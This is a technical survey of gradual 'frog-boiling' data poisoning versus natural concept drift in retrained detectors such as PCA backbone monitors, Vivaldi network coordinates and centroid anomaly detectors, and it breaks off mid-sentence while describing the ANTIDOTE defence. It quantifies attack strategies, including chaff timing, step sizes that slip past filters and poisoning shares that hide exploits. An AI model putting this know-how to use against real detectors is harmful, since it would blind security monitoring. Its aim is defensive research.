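# Telling gradual data poisoning from natural concept drift in retrained detectors

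## Retrained detectors, concept drift and gradual poisoning

A retrained detector is a model that flags unwanted inputs, such as attack traffic on a network or malicious apps in a store, and that its operators periodically refit on data it has recently accepted. Refitting lets the model adapt as its inputs change, but it also gives outsiders some influence over the model, since anyone who can send traffic through the network or submit an app can supply a little of the data for the next refit. If an attacker uses this influence slowly enough, the resulting changes look much like the ordinary ones the operators want the model to follow. Researchers have encountered this problem in network measurement, traffic monitoring, industrial control, malware detection and data-stream mining. Security researchers call it frog-boiling or a "boiling frog" attack, while data-stream researchers call it adversarial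 concept drift.

### One turn of the retraining loop

The example here is a monitor that looks for abnormal traffic surges on an internet backbone, the high-capacity links that join a network's large sites. It mainly looks for denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a target with traffic until it stops working. The example is based on the detector that Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. Their data came from the Abilene backbone, which had 12 sites and 54 links. This total counts each two-way line as two links and includes one entry link and one exit link for each site. Each link provides one reading of average traffic volume every five minutes, or 2,016 readings a week.

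The monitor collects these readings from Monday to Sunday. The data that arrive between two retrainings form a batch. On Sunday night the operators filter the batch by throwing out readings that set off an alarm, and they may reject the whole week if it looks too different from earlier ones. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) assumes the same filter for detectors that watch the sensors of industrial plants. These detectors are retrained only on data that raise no alert, so only gradual changes get in.

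The operators refit the model on the remaining data. On Abilene the method was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the link volumes mostly rise and fall together. Normal traffic lies close to the space that four such directions span. The residual is the part of a reading that these four directions don't explain, and a residual above a threshold raises an alarm. On Monday the operators deploy the new model, which screens the coming week's traffic. The same model also filters the next batch of training data, so the data that pass this week help decide which data will pass next week.

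Some operators retrain on the newest batch alone, while the training procedure in *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), another study of industrial detectors, mixes in part of the old training data. Some retrain when a drift detector signals a change, instead of on a fixed schedule. A drift detector is a separate program that monitors the model's errors or the statistics of the data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a warning signal starts a buffer of recent data, a new classifier trains on that buffer in the background, and a second signal replaces the old classifier with the new one. An attacker who can trigger both signals can therefore influence when the model changes as well as what it changes to.

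Every filter compares new data with a reference, which may be a stored dataset or only a summary of one. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) lists the common choices. A fixed reference stays as it was at the start, for example the monitor's first week. A growing reference also includes all data since then. A sliding reference covers a recent period of constant length, such as the last week, and moves forward in time. A per-batch test accepts or rejects single points, or a whole batch, by their distance from the current reference, without accounting for how far the reference itself has moved.

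### Why the data change

Operators refit the monitor every week because traffic keeps changing. Customers join and leave, engineers reroute lines, and evening video raises volumes every year. Hinder and colleagues list seasons, shifting demand and ageing sensors among the usual causes of change, and Korycki and Krawczyk add the case of a sensor that suddenly breaks, forcing the whole system around it to adapt. In security, the unwanted inputs also change because the people behind them change their methods. After a year of growth, a monitor fitted only once would raise alarms on ordinary evenings.

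All of this is called concept drift, which means any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The field calls this distribution at time t, p<sub>t</sub>(x, y), the concept. Here x is the input (the 54 link volumes) and y is its label (normal or attack). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start d<sub>s</sub> and end d<sub>e</sub>, two times at which the distributions differ. The drift's width is d<sub>e</sub> − d<sub>s</sub>.

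The definition of concept drift doesn't depend on the cause, so it covers both a batch that an attacker has doctored and a batch from a busy holiday week. In this report, natural drift means concept drift that nobody produced in order to change the model, and adversarial drift means concept drift that someone produced in order to change or defeat it.

### Sudden, incremental, gradual and recurring drift

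Suppose the average traffic on a link rises from 100 units to 130. In sudden drift, the change has zero width: a large customer connects, and every reading from then on reflects the new state. In incremental drift, the average passes through values that belong to neither the old state nor the new, such as 101 and 102, as thousands of households move one by one to faster lines. In gradual drift, as most of the literature uses the term, the two states coexist for a while. For example, engineers might try out a new route for an hour, then for whole evenings, then permanently, so that readings near 130 turn up more and more often among readings near 100. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as when a university's term begins and traffic on its link goes back to last autumn's pattern.

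Korycki and Krawczyk put this into formulas. Let D₀ be the old distribution and D₁ the new one, and let the transition run from instance t₁ to instance t₂. The weight

α<sub>j</sub> = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

then climbs from 0 to 1. Under incremental drift, instance j has the distribution (1 − α<sub>j</sub>)D₀ + α<sub>j</sub>D₁. Under gradual drift, instance j comes from D₁ if a random number δ between 0 and 1 is at most α<sub>j</sub>, and from D₀ otherwise. There is a catch here. If δ is uniform and fresh for each instance, the two recipes are the same, because to draw from a mixture is to pick one of its parts at random. The formulas alone therefore do not separate the two kinds. The difference lies in the verbal definition, in which incremental drift passes through intermediate concepts, like the link at 115 units.

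An attacker can imitate incremental drift by making false readings a little larger each week, or gradual drift by keeping their size the same and sending more of them each week.

Both kinds of drift are hard to notice early on, even when nobody is trying to hide them. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the first few instances from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise, and that a chain of very small differences shows up only over a longer period. The intermediate steps of an incremental drift may not even be statistically significant, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). Noise does not count as drift, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers from the definition. Filtering out outliers is therefore sensible, but it may also discard the first signs of natural drift.

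### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), and either factor can change. In virtual drift, p(x) changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, a new video service might double the load on some links, but a flood would still be recognisable as one. In real drift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input needs a different label. A traffic volume that indicated an attack last year might be normal for a Saturday night this year. Detecting real drift usually requires labelled data.

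The backbone monitor has no labels and works from volumes alone. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) observes that only drift in the inputs can be detected in such unsupervised settings. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that virtual drift can still trigger false alarms and force resource-intensive adaptation that the classifier did not need.

Papers on drift use terms inconsistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) has a table of synonyms, in which a change in p(x) alone is also called "covariate shift". Some authors use "concept drift" only for changes in p(y | x) and call changes in p(x) alone "data drift". "Real" is the most confusing term. When contrasted with "virtual" drift, "real" drift means a change in p(y | x), but Korycki and Krawczyk also contrast "real" with "adversarial" drift, where "real" means natural. In "gradual poisoning", "gradual" has its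 everyday sense, which covers anything slow.

### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker who wants a flood to go unnoticed can change the flood or tamper with the monitor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes these attacks by the stage at which they happen. Data poisoning happens during training, when the attacker adds samples to the training data or alters existing ones. Evasion happens once the model is in use, when the attacker modifies an input so that the model gets it wrong. Older papers make the same distinction in other terms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* calls attacks that manipulate training data "causative" and those that exploit the existing classifier "exploratory".

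On the backbone, evasion would mean shaping the flood so that its residual stays under this week's threshold, without changing the model. In poisoning, an attacker who controls one site starts earlier, sending useless extra traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, along the route that the flood will later take. The chaff makes volumes on that route vary widely. Because PCA fits the directions of largest variation, refitting tilts them towards the route. When the flood comes, the model treats much of it as normal variation, so the residual stays small.

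Retraining makes it harder to distinguish evasion from poisoning, because a disguised input that gets past the filter joins the batch used for the next refit, whether or not the attacker meant to change the model. Evasion alone can also cause drift. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, study attackers who probe a deployed classifier and then change their inputs to evade it, which shifts the data at test time. This is adversarial drift under the definition above, but it is poisoning only if the attacker means the data to change the model.

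In one-shot poisoning, all the false data enter in a single batch; on the backbone, the attacker sends chaff throughout the week before the flood. In a frog-boiling attack, the attacker spreads the poisoning over many batches, keeping each step small enough to pass the current test while aiming for a large total shift. The name comes from the popular story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in cold water that someone heats slowly. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues ran the attack against defended network coordinate systems, in which computers estimate the delays between them from positions on a virtual map. They credit similar attacks on outlier detection to earlier papers, the oldest from 1987.

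Two quantities describe either form of attack. The poisoning fraction, ν, is the share of a batch that the attacker supplies. The displacement is how far the model has moved from where it would be if trained only on clean data. Timing also matters. In the industrial study, an attacker who does not know the retraining schedule has to inject false data repeatedly to be sure that some is included when the model is retrained.

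### The operator's dilemma

In an invented example, the link averages 100 units, and the per-batch test accepts any week whose average is within 5 units of the reference. With a fixed reference of 100, no accepted week can average more than 105, even under attack. But if honest traffic grows by 2 units a week, it reaches 106 in the third week, and that week and every later one fail the test. A growing reference, the average of all weeks accepted so far, only delays the failure until the fifth week, when honest traffic averages 110 and the reference is 104. With a sliding reference, last week's average, honest growth always passes, but so does an attacker who raises the weekly average by 4 units each week, bringing the reference to 140 after ten weeks.

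Operators have to let a detector adapt or it goes stale, but if they accept every small change, an attacker can gradually shift what it treats as normal. Chan-Tin and colleagues argue that any network coordinate system has this weakness, because network conditions really do change and the system has to accept new coordinates. The slides *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* make the point for intrusion detection, where behaviour shifts and frequent retraining gives attackers an opening. Tightening the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it also rejects honest growth that is faster than the attacker's steps. The dilemma depends on operators having only the per-batch test. They could also keep old references, add up small deviations over months, or check where the data came from.

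The operators then have to determine whether something changed and who caused it. The first question is statistical, and for small steps the answer depends on looking back far enough. The second is harder, because a month of chaff and a month of new customers can produce the same volumes on the same links. Most methods for handling drift don't address it. As Sethi and Kantardzic put it, these methods treat drift as a benign change that updating the model will fix. They propose some signs of adversarial drift, including that only the malicious inputs change. On the backbone, volumes alone may not reveal the cause, and the operators might have to find out which site the extra traffic entered from and whether anyone there has a use for it.

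## How small steps pass each test and when they add up

A per-batch test limits one step at a time. If it accepts a batch average up to a distance τ from the current reference, refitting on that batch can move the reference by as much as τ, and the next test measures from the new position. After T batches, the reference can be as far as Tτ from its starting point even though every batch passed. A smaller τ slows this movement but does not limit the total. Building more assumptions about the data into the model would reduce an attacker's influence, but as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) noted in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, the model would also learn less from honest data.

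Tτ is a worst case, reached only if the reference moves all the way to each new batch and the attacker controls the whole batch average. Many retrained detectors keep some old data, and most batches contain clean data, both of which pull the model back. Depending on how much old and clean data there is, the same small steps can move the model as far as the attacker wants or stop moving it almost immediately.

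### Frog-boiling on a live network

Chan-Tin and colleagues showed small steps adding up in a running system when they attacked Vivaldi, a network coordinate system that places computers, or nodes, on a virtual map to predict the delays between them. A node contacts a peer, measures the real delay and learns the peer's claimed position. It then moves a little closer to the peer if the map overestimates the delay, or away if the map underestimates it. Because the peer reports its own position, it can move other nodes around the map by lying.

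They ran an open-source version of Vivaldi on PlanetLab, a worldwide testbed of research machines, with 200 to 600 nodes available. Each node updated its position every ten seconds, and the network settled for two hours before the attackers joined. The main measure was the median relative error, where relative error is the gap between the predicted and measured delay divided by the measured delay. Without an attack it was 0.11, so a typical prediction was off by 11%.

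The defence was two outlier filters that Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed in 2007. Both use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading lies from the average in units of the usual spread. One filter compares a peer's reported error, its delay and the change in its position since the last update with the 64 most recent updates from all peers. The other adds the node's own error and movement, and compares all five values with everything the node has accepted. A node ignores any update that fails either filter and leaves it out of the history. Chan-Tin and colleagues tuned both thresholds on an attack-free network.

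The attacker first claims a position close to the victim's. At each later contact, it moves the claimed position 2 milliseconds towards a remote target (distances on the map are delays). None of the filtered variables measures how far a peer has moved in total, so the filters detect only the individual 2-millisecond moves.

With 5% of the nodes malicious, the median relative error was 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after fourteen. By then the victims had contacted each attacker only about ten times. The team compared this with an older attack in which malicious nodes claim random positions. With 11% of the nodes malicious and the filters switched off, that attack's error never rose above 0.23. The gradual attack therefore caused more than twice the error with about half as many malicious nodes, even though the filters were on.

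The two-hour figure may be unreliable. In a separate experiment in the same paper, steps of 2 milliseconds with 11% attackers left the median error unchanged for about four hours, and it is hard to see how fewer attackers could have had an effect sooner. The fourteen-hour figure has better support, since another run with 5% attackers also ended above 0.5.

That separate experiment varied the step size:

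| Step per contact | Effect on the median relative error, 11% attackers |
|---|---|
| 2 ms | starts to rise after about 4 hours |
| 5 or 10 ms | starts to rise after about 2 hours; 0.6 after 16 hours at 10 ms |
| 50 or 100 ms | rises, but only to 0.4 after 16 hours |
| 250 ms | the attack fails |

The filters stopped the largest steps and reduced the effect of other large ones, so the attacker had to find an intermediate step size.

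Chan-Tin and colleagues also attacked a defence by Kaafar and colleagues that uses trusted nodes and a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value of a noisy quantity from earlier ones. In the test, 8% of the nodes were trusted. They took measurements only from each other and supplied the filter's parameters. Each ordinary node used those parameters and its own past errors to predict the error of its next update, and rejected the update if the actual error was too far from the prediction. The trusted nodes therefore determined how much change counted as normal, but attackers could still influence the past errors used in each prediction.

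This time the attackers pushed one part of the network one way and the rest the other way. The measure of the split was the nodes' distance from the centre of the opposite group divided by their distance from the centre of their own, so a ratio of 1 means no split. In simulation, with 20% attackers and steps of 10, the ratio reached 2.2, and the filter flagged very few of the false updates. The median relative error hardly changed, so an operator who watched only that number would have thought the network was healthy.

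The last defence, Veracity, relies on witnesses instead of statistics. Seven assigned nodes measure their delay to a peer, and at least four must find its claimed position less than 40% off. The node receiving the update then checks with seven random nodes whether accepting it would change the receiving node's average error by more than 20%. On PlanetLab, with about 470 nodes and 15% attackers, steps of 15 pushed the ratio to 3 in under three hours without failing either check. The 20% rule has the same flaw as a per-batch test, because it compares the position after an update with the position just before it. The witnesses are also ordinary nodes, so the attack shifts their positions too.

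These results don't carry over directly to other retrained models, because coordinate systems help the attacker in two ways. The Mahalanobis filters compare a peer's claim only with that peer's previous claim, so the claimed position can end up very far from the victim, and a more distant claim pulls the victim harder. Honest nodes also work out their positions from what their peers tell them, so they absorb the error and pass it on. A detector that rejects points by their distance from its own centre limits how hard each point can pull. If its honest inputs come from customers who know nothing of the model, the attack doesn't shift those inputs.

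### When the attacker supplies every accepted point

The centroid detector is simple enough to analyse exactly. It stores the mean c of the points in its memory and accepts a new point x if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, for a fixed radius r. Researchers have used versions of it for network intrusion, wireless sensors and jet engine vibration. An attacker with a malicious input A outside the radius wants to move the centre until A is inside. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, pictures this as a sphere that shifts over several rounds until it covers the attacker's target.

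In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how much effort this takes an attacker. The journal version (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), which has the same title, states the assumptions most clearly. It assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, and can add points but cannot change stored ones. The initial centre comes from clean data, and a point moves the centre only if the detector accepts it. The displacement D is the distance the centre has moved towards A, measured in radii.

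The attacker's best point lies on the line from c to A, at the edge of the accepted region. Anything further out fails the test, and any other accepted point moves the centre less toward A. In one dimension, with A on the right, that point is c + r.

Suppose first that the detector never forgets. It starts with n clean points, and every later point is the attacker's. The i-th attack point brings the memory to n + i points, so it moves the centre by r/(n + i). After i points the displacement in radii is

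D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e<sup>D</sup> − 1) points. This number grows exponentially with D because each accepted point makes the memory larger, which reduces the effect of the next one. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof of it.

Now let the memory hold exactly n points. When a new point comes in, the detector removes one that sits at the current mean, a rule that Kloft and Laskov call average-out. The update is

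c' = c + (x − c)/n,

and with x = c + r the centre moves by r/n every time. The weight of a new point never falls. The displacement is i/n, so moving the centre D radii takes nD points. For n = 1,000 and D = 5, that is 5,000 points against about 147,000 for the growing memory.

A real sliding window drops its oldest point, not an average one. Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules alike because the attack progresses linearly under both, but the constants differ. The oldest point lies on the side the attack is moving away from, so removing it pushes the centre further in the attack's direction. In the long run the centre moves about 2r/n per point, twice as fast as under the average-out rule. The table gives the approximate number of attack points needed for each type of memory when n = 1,000.

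| Displacement in radii | Growing memory | Fixed, drops an average point | Fixed, drops the oldest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

The exponential protects well against a distant target but hardly at all against a near one. A detector with a growing memory also adapts ever more slowly to natural drift, so Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise.

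They tried two other removal rules. On average, dropping a random point gives the same result as the average-out rule. When they instead dropped the stored point nearest to the new one, the displacement still grew linearly in a simulation with 100 starting points and 500 attack points, although this rule looks safer because it should keep the old honest points in memory. In two dimensions the attack was about as slow as against a growing memory, but in 100 dimensions it was faster than against the average-out rule.

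All these counts assume that the centre moves after every point. Many operators retrain far less often, and between two retrainings the attacker has to place every point at the same edge. With a growing memory, the attacker needs the fewest points to move the centre D radii in T retrainings if the memory grows by the same factor each time. This takes n[(1 − D/T)<sup>−T</sup> − 1] points. With n = 1,000, D = 5 and ten retrainings, the attacker needs about a million points, compared with 147,000 if the centre moves after every point. With five retrainings, no number of points is enough, because one retraining can never move the centre a full radius.

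### Honest data pull the centre back

An attacker who supplies every accepted point is rare. Let the operators refit from scratch on each new batch, and let the attacker supply a fraction ν of it, all at c + r. The rest is honest, has its mean at zero, and for now always passes the test. The new centre is the average of the batch:

c' = ν(c + r) + (1 − ν) · 0 = ν(c + r).

With ν = 0.05 and r = 3, the first batch moves the centre from 0 to 0.15. The second moves it to 0.05 × 3.15 = 0.1575, and the third to 0.1579. The centre stops where c' = c, which gives

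c = νr/(1 − ν),

or just under 0.158. Another thousand batches would not push it past that point. The further the centre gets from zero, the harder the honest data pull it back, and soon their pull equals the attacker's push. Patience gains the attacker very little here, since the first batch alone achieves 95% of everything the attack can ever achieve.

Kloft and Laskov proved the corresponding result for a detector that updates after each point under the average-out rule. Each new point is the attacker's with probability ν and honest otherwise. The expected displacement after i points, honest ones included, is

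E(D<sub>i</sub>) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)<sup>i</sup>] · ν/(1 − ν).

The bracket rises from 0 to 1, so the limit is still ν/(1 − ν) radii, and the memory n affects only how fast the centre approaches it. With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.05, the centre covers 95% of the distance after about 3,150 points, of which the attacker supplies about 160. Chance doesn't help the attacker much, because the variance shrinks towards zero as the memory and the number of points grow. In a simulation of half a million points with n = 100,000 and ν = 0.05, the centre closely followed the predicted curve.

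This guarantee is stronger than the exponential one because a steady supply of honest data prevents the attacker from reaching a distant target, while a growing memory only makes the target harder to reach. To move the centre 5 radii, the attacker would need five sixths of the data.

### How near real exploits lie

Whether a limit of 0.05 radii protects anything depends on where the malicious inputs are. Kloft and Laskov measured this on web traffic, using 2,950 ordinary requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and 69 attacks of 20 kinds that they generated with Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

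The exploits turned out to lie close to the boundary, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside it. Turned round, the limit says that an attacker needs at least

ν = D/(1 + D)

of the traffic to hide an exploit at distance D. For the twenty exploits this comes to between 5.5% and 15.2%. They checked the figure for one of them, an attack on Microsoft's web server with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. In simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

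Kloft and Laskov argue that 5% to 15% of all requests is a lot of traffic for an attacker to supply on a busy site. A small site has much less protection, because the attacker needs a share of the traffic, not an absolute amount. A growing memory would help little here, because at a distance of 0.18 radii the attacker would need only about 10% more points than with a fixed memory.

Kloft and Laskov tested an attacker with full control on the same data, using a memory of 250 requests and the rule that drops the nearest neighbour. The attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the memory, or fewer than 90 requests, before the detector accepted the exploit. An arbitrary point in the space of byte sequences may not correspond to any real request, so they spliced together pieces of ordinary requests and put the result in the body of a GET request, a part that servers should ignore. The spliced requests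 were long, which could make them easier to detect. The attack progressed about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts.

### When honest points start to fail the test

The limit of νr/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector accepts all honest data wherever its centre is. A real detector applies the same test to honest and malicious points, so as its centre moves right, it rejects honest points on the far left that now fall outside the radius. The remaining honest points lie further right on average, so they pull the centre back less. There are also fewer of them, so the attacker's share of the accepted data grows.

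Suppose the honest data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r is still 3. At first the detector rejects 0.27% of honest points. With ν = 0.05, the correction only changes where the centre stops from 0.158 to 0.163. With ν = 0.30, it changes from 1.29 to 1.53. Above roughly ν = 0.325, the centre doesn't stop at all.

At ν = 0.35, the simple formula predicts that the centre will stop at 1.62. It actually moves to 1.05 after one refit, then to 1.48, 1.72, 1.89 and 2.03. It seems to be levelling off, and for several more refits it gains less than 0.15 each time, but then it speeds up. After eleven refits it is at 3.17, where the detector rejects more than half of the honest data and the attacker supplies most of what it accepts. After thirteen it is at 5.33 and hardly any honest points pass. From then on the centre moves about one full radius per refit, as it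 does when the attacker supplies all the data.

With ν = 0.05, tightening the radius to r = 2 lowers the simple limit from 0.158 to 0.105, so a small attacker achieves less. But the detector also starts to lose honest points sooner, and the share needed for a runaway drops from 32.5% to about 26%.

The attacker's share of the traffic may not be constant. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic by day sends about 34% at night if honest traffic falls to a tenth and the attacker's stays the same. A detector that refits every few minutes would then train on batches above the runaway threshold for r = 3, while a detector that refits once a day would train on day and night traffic together, which would keep the share well below the threshold.

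Refitting the radius creates another opening. Kloft and Laskov keep r fixed because, as they note, updating it would expose the radius to poisoning as well. Suppose the operators set r to k standard deviations of the accepted data. An attacker who places half the false points at each edge leaves the centre alone and widens the spread. If the honest data have variance 1 and all pass, the variance s² follows

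(s²)' = (1 − ν) + νk²s².

For k = 3 and ν = 0.05, the variance settles at 1.73 and the radius grows from 3 to 3.9. Once ν reaches 1/k², about 11% for k = 3, the radius grows without limit. That is a third of the share an attacker needs to move the centre without limit.

Natural drift doesn't remove the limit. Kloft and Laskov assume that the honest mean never moves, but the batch calculation works without that assumption. If the honest mean shifts by a steady amount s per refit in the direction of the attack, and honest points still pass, the displacement from the clean model settles at ν(r − s)/(1 − ν). If it shifts the other way, s is negative and the limit rises slightly. With ν = 0.05 and r = 3, the limit is 0.158 without drift and 0.184 when s = −0.5.

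### Watching the false alarms

Since a runaway centre loses honest points, operators can look for the loss. Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that monitors its false positive rate, the fraction of honest points it rejects. If the rate exceeds a maximum α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. Honest points now have to pass the same test as the attacker's, and the proof also assumes that the honest data are symmetric around their mean. Under these conditions the expected displacement never exceeds

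[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

radii. With α = 0 this is the earlier limit. With ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005 it is 0.058 instead of 0.053, so the rule restores nearly all the protection that honest rejections had taken away.

In the normal-distribution example, the false positive rate reaches 0.5% when the centre has moved by 0.4. An attacker with 35% of the data moves the centre further than that in the first refit, which raises the rate from 0.27% to 2.6%, so such a monitor would catch the attack before the runaway starts. An attacker with 5% raises the rate only to 0.31% and goes unnoticed. An attacker with up to about 11% can hold the centre just short of 0.4 for as long as the attack lasts. This displacement of 0.13 radii would have been enough to hide several of the twenty exploits in the web experiment.

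Kloft and Laskov chose α = 0.005 by experiment. They ran poisoning attacks that made up different shares of the traffic and recorded the highest false positive rate on a held-out set of 500 clean requests. On a set that size, 0.5% is two or three requests, so the estimate is coarse. In practice, they suggest storing new training data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false positive rate on it before updating the centre.

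The operators also need to know which of the rejected points were honest. The experiment could rely on a clean set because the honest traffic came from one fixed collection. In a changing network, an old clean set goes out of date, and a fresh one may contain the attacker's points. The rate alone can't distinguish drift from an attack. In the normal example, it is 0.5% both when the mean of the honest data shifts by 0.4 between two refits and when an attacker has dragged the centre by 0.4. If the shift is honest, the rule stops the updates just when the detector needs them, and if the honest data keep moving, false alarms increase until someone switches the updates back on.

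## What a gradual attack costs compared with a single large injection

A frog-boiling attack gets past filters that would stop one big injection, but it still takes considerable effort. The burden on the attacker depends on the number of false points, their volume (the total traffic sent, for example), the elapsed time, and the work of learning about the model. The share of false data also matters because a batch full of false points is easier to notice. That share can be large in one batch but tiny across all the data the model has ever seen.

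Whether a gradual attack takes fewer resources than a single large injection depends on the measure. Suppose a detector collects 20,000 points a week. One attacker supplies 10,000 of them in a single week, and another supplies 1,000 a week for twenty weeks. The fast attacker fills half of one batch but contributes less than 1% of the year's data. The slow attacker fills only 5% of each batch, but sends twice as many points in total and has to keep going for almost five months.

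The comparison also depends on the filter. If the centroid detector from the previous section has 1,000 clean points in memory and its test is switched off, a single false point 5,005 radii away moves the centre by 5 radii. With the test on, and a memory that drops an average point each time, the same shift takes 5,000 points. Nearly all of those points are needed only to get past the test, so a gradual attack uses extra points for no benefit where the test is absent or weak.

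### How extra variance tilts the traffic monitor

The backbone monitor is the best-documented case of one team trying both a fast and a slow attack. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) assumes that the attacker controls one entry site and can add chaff along the route of the planned flood but can't remove anyone's traffic. Falsifying the site's volume reports would be risky because they would disagree with neighbouring sites' reports.

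The attack works because PCA keeps the directions with the largest variance. In an invented example, normal traffic varies independently along two axes, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 2 along the second. The target route lies along the second axis. A monitor that keeps one direction keeps the first, so a flood on the target route shows up entirely as residual.

Now the attacker adds chaff that follows the main swing at half its size, plus a constant that keeps the amount from going negative. The constant has no effect because PCA subtracts the mean. The variance along the second axis rises from 4 to 29, and the covariance between the two axes is now 50. The fitted direction tilts by 27° towards the route. The flood's squared residual, which the monitor compares with its threshold, falls by 21%. If the chaff follows the swing at full size, the tilt is 46° and the squared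 residual falls by 51%.

The chaff's timing matters because random chaff with the same variance as the half-size chaff would not tilt the direction at all. The first axis would still have by far the larger variance. On a real network, many routes share links, so random chaff has some effect, but chaff from an attacker who knows the current traffic has a larger effect.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker can see the volume y(t) on the entry link and adds

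c(t) = (max{0, y(t) − α})<sup>θ</sup>,

where α is usually the link's average and θ sets the strength, so chaff goes in only when the link is already busy. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. They included this unrealistic attacker to find the limits of the method. Even with that freedom, the approximate optimum was to add chaff only along the target route.

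### One week of poisoning against several

For the one-week attack, the team poisoned one flow at a time in a week of real Abilene traffic. A flow is all the traffic from one site to another. They then simulated a flood on that flow in every five-minute slot of the following week. With 144 flows and 2,016 slots, they simulated about 290,000 floods. When trained on clean data, the monitor missed 3.67% of them.

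When a locally informed attacker raised the average traffic on the route's links by 10%, the monitor missed 28% of floods. With a globally informed attacker, it missed 38% at the same increase and over 90% at a 30% increase, though an increase that large would probably attract attention. Even a 28% chance of success is useful to an attacker who can try again five minutes after a failed flood.

Publications differ on how much 10% extra traffic increases the share of floods missed. In their 2008 abstract, Rubinstein and colleagues reported a sixfold rise, from 4% to 24%, and found that 4% extra traffic was enough to double the share. In *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein calls the rise from 10% extra traffic sevenfold.

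Changing the threshold doesn't repair the damage. The 2009 tests included curves of detections against false alarms over the full range of thresholds. With 20% extra traffic, the average curve was already close to that of a detector that guesses at random. Keeping more principal components doesn't help either, according to the 2008 abstract.

In the multi-week attack, the locally informed attacker raises the average traffic on the route by a constant factor each week. The operators filter the data and refit PCA from scratch at the end of each week. The team tried weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. After three weeks, the monitor missed 50% of the floods at 5% growth and more than 70% at 15% growth. A one-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic to make the monitor miss 50% of the floods.

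*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* concludes that multi-week attacks need much less chaff and only moderately more time. That is true of the weekly step, which is 5% instead of 18%, but the growth compounds, so the totals look different. In the table, total extra traffic of 100% means an amount of chaff equal to the links' normal weekly traffic, and the multi-week volumes are calculated from the growth rates.

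| Attack | Weeks | Extra traffic in the last week | Total extra traffic | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| One week | 1 | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| 5% growth a week | 3 | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| 15% growth a week | 3 | 52% | 99% | over 70% |

To reach a 50% chance of evasion, the slow attacker sends about 1.7 times as much chaff as the fast one and needs three weeks instead of one. In its busiest week, it still sends 16% extra, compared with 18% for the fast attacker. It has to send nearly as much because the operators refit from scratch and train the final model only on the last week's data. Chaff from earlier weeks affects that model only by helping more of the later chaff get past the filter.

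Slower growth increases the total chaff the attacker has to send. At 2% growth a week, traffic on the route takes eight weeks to reach 17% above normal, and by then the attacker has sent chaff equal to 75% of a normal week's volume. At 1% a week, reaching the same level takes sixteen weeks and 143% of a normal week's volume.

A slow attacker gets a larger share of the chaff accepted. When the chaff grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the monitor rejected only about 5% of it each week. At 15%, the monitor rejected much more at first, but after about a month the rate had fallen to the same level because the monitor had learned to treat the chaff as normal. An operator watching the number of rejected readings would have seen an apparent improvement while the model got worse. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that growth of 2% to 5% a week can greatly increase the share of missed floods while the poisoning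 goes undetected.

One weakness of the comparison is that the two attacks ran on different data. The six months of Abilene traffic changed so much that PCA didn't work reliably from one week to the next, even without an attack. For the multi-week test, the team therefore generated artificial traffic from daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional surges, with no change from week to week. They argue that this is an easy case for PCA, so a successful attack is a strong result.

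Steady traffic is a fair test of PCA, but it also makes a slow attack easiest to see by other means. If nothing else grows, a route whose traffic rises 5% every week stands out on a simple plot of weekly averages. The experiment doesn't show whether legitimate changes in traffic on the real network would have hidden this growth or disrupted the attacker's schedule.

### ANTIDOTE

The defence that gave the 2009 paper its name keeps the structure of the monitor and replaces the statistics inside it. Ordinary PCA looks for directions with a large standard deviation, which a few extreme readings can inflate. ANTIDOTE looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD),

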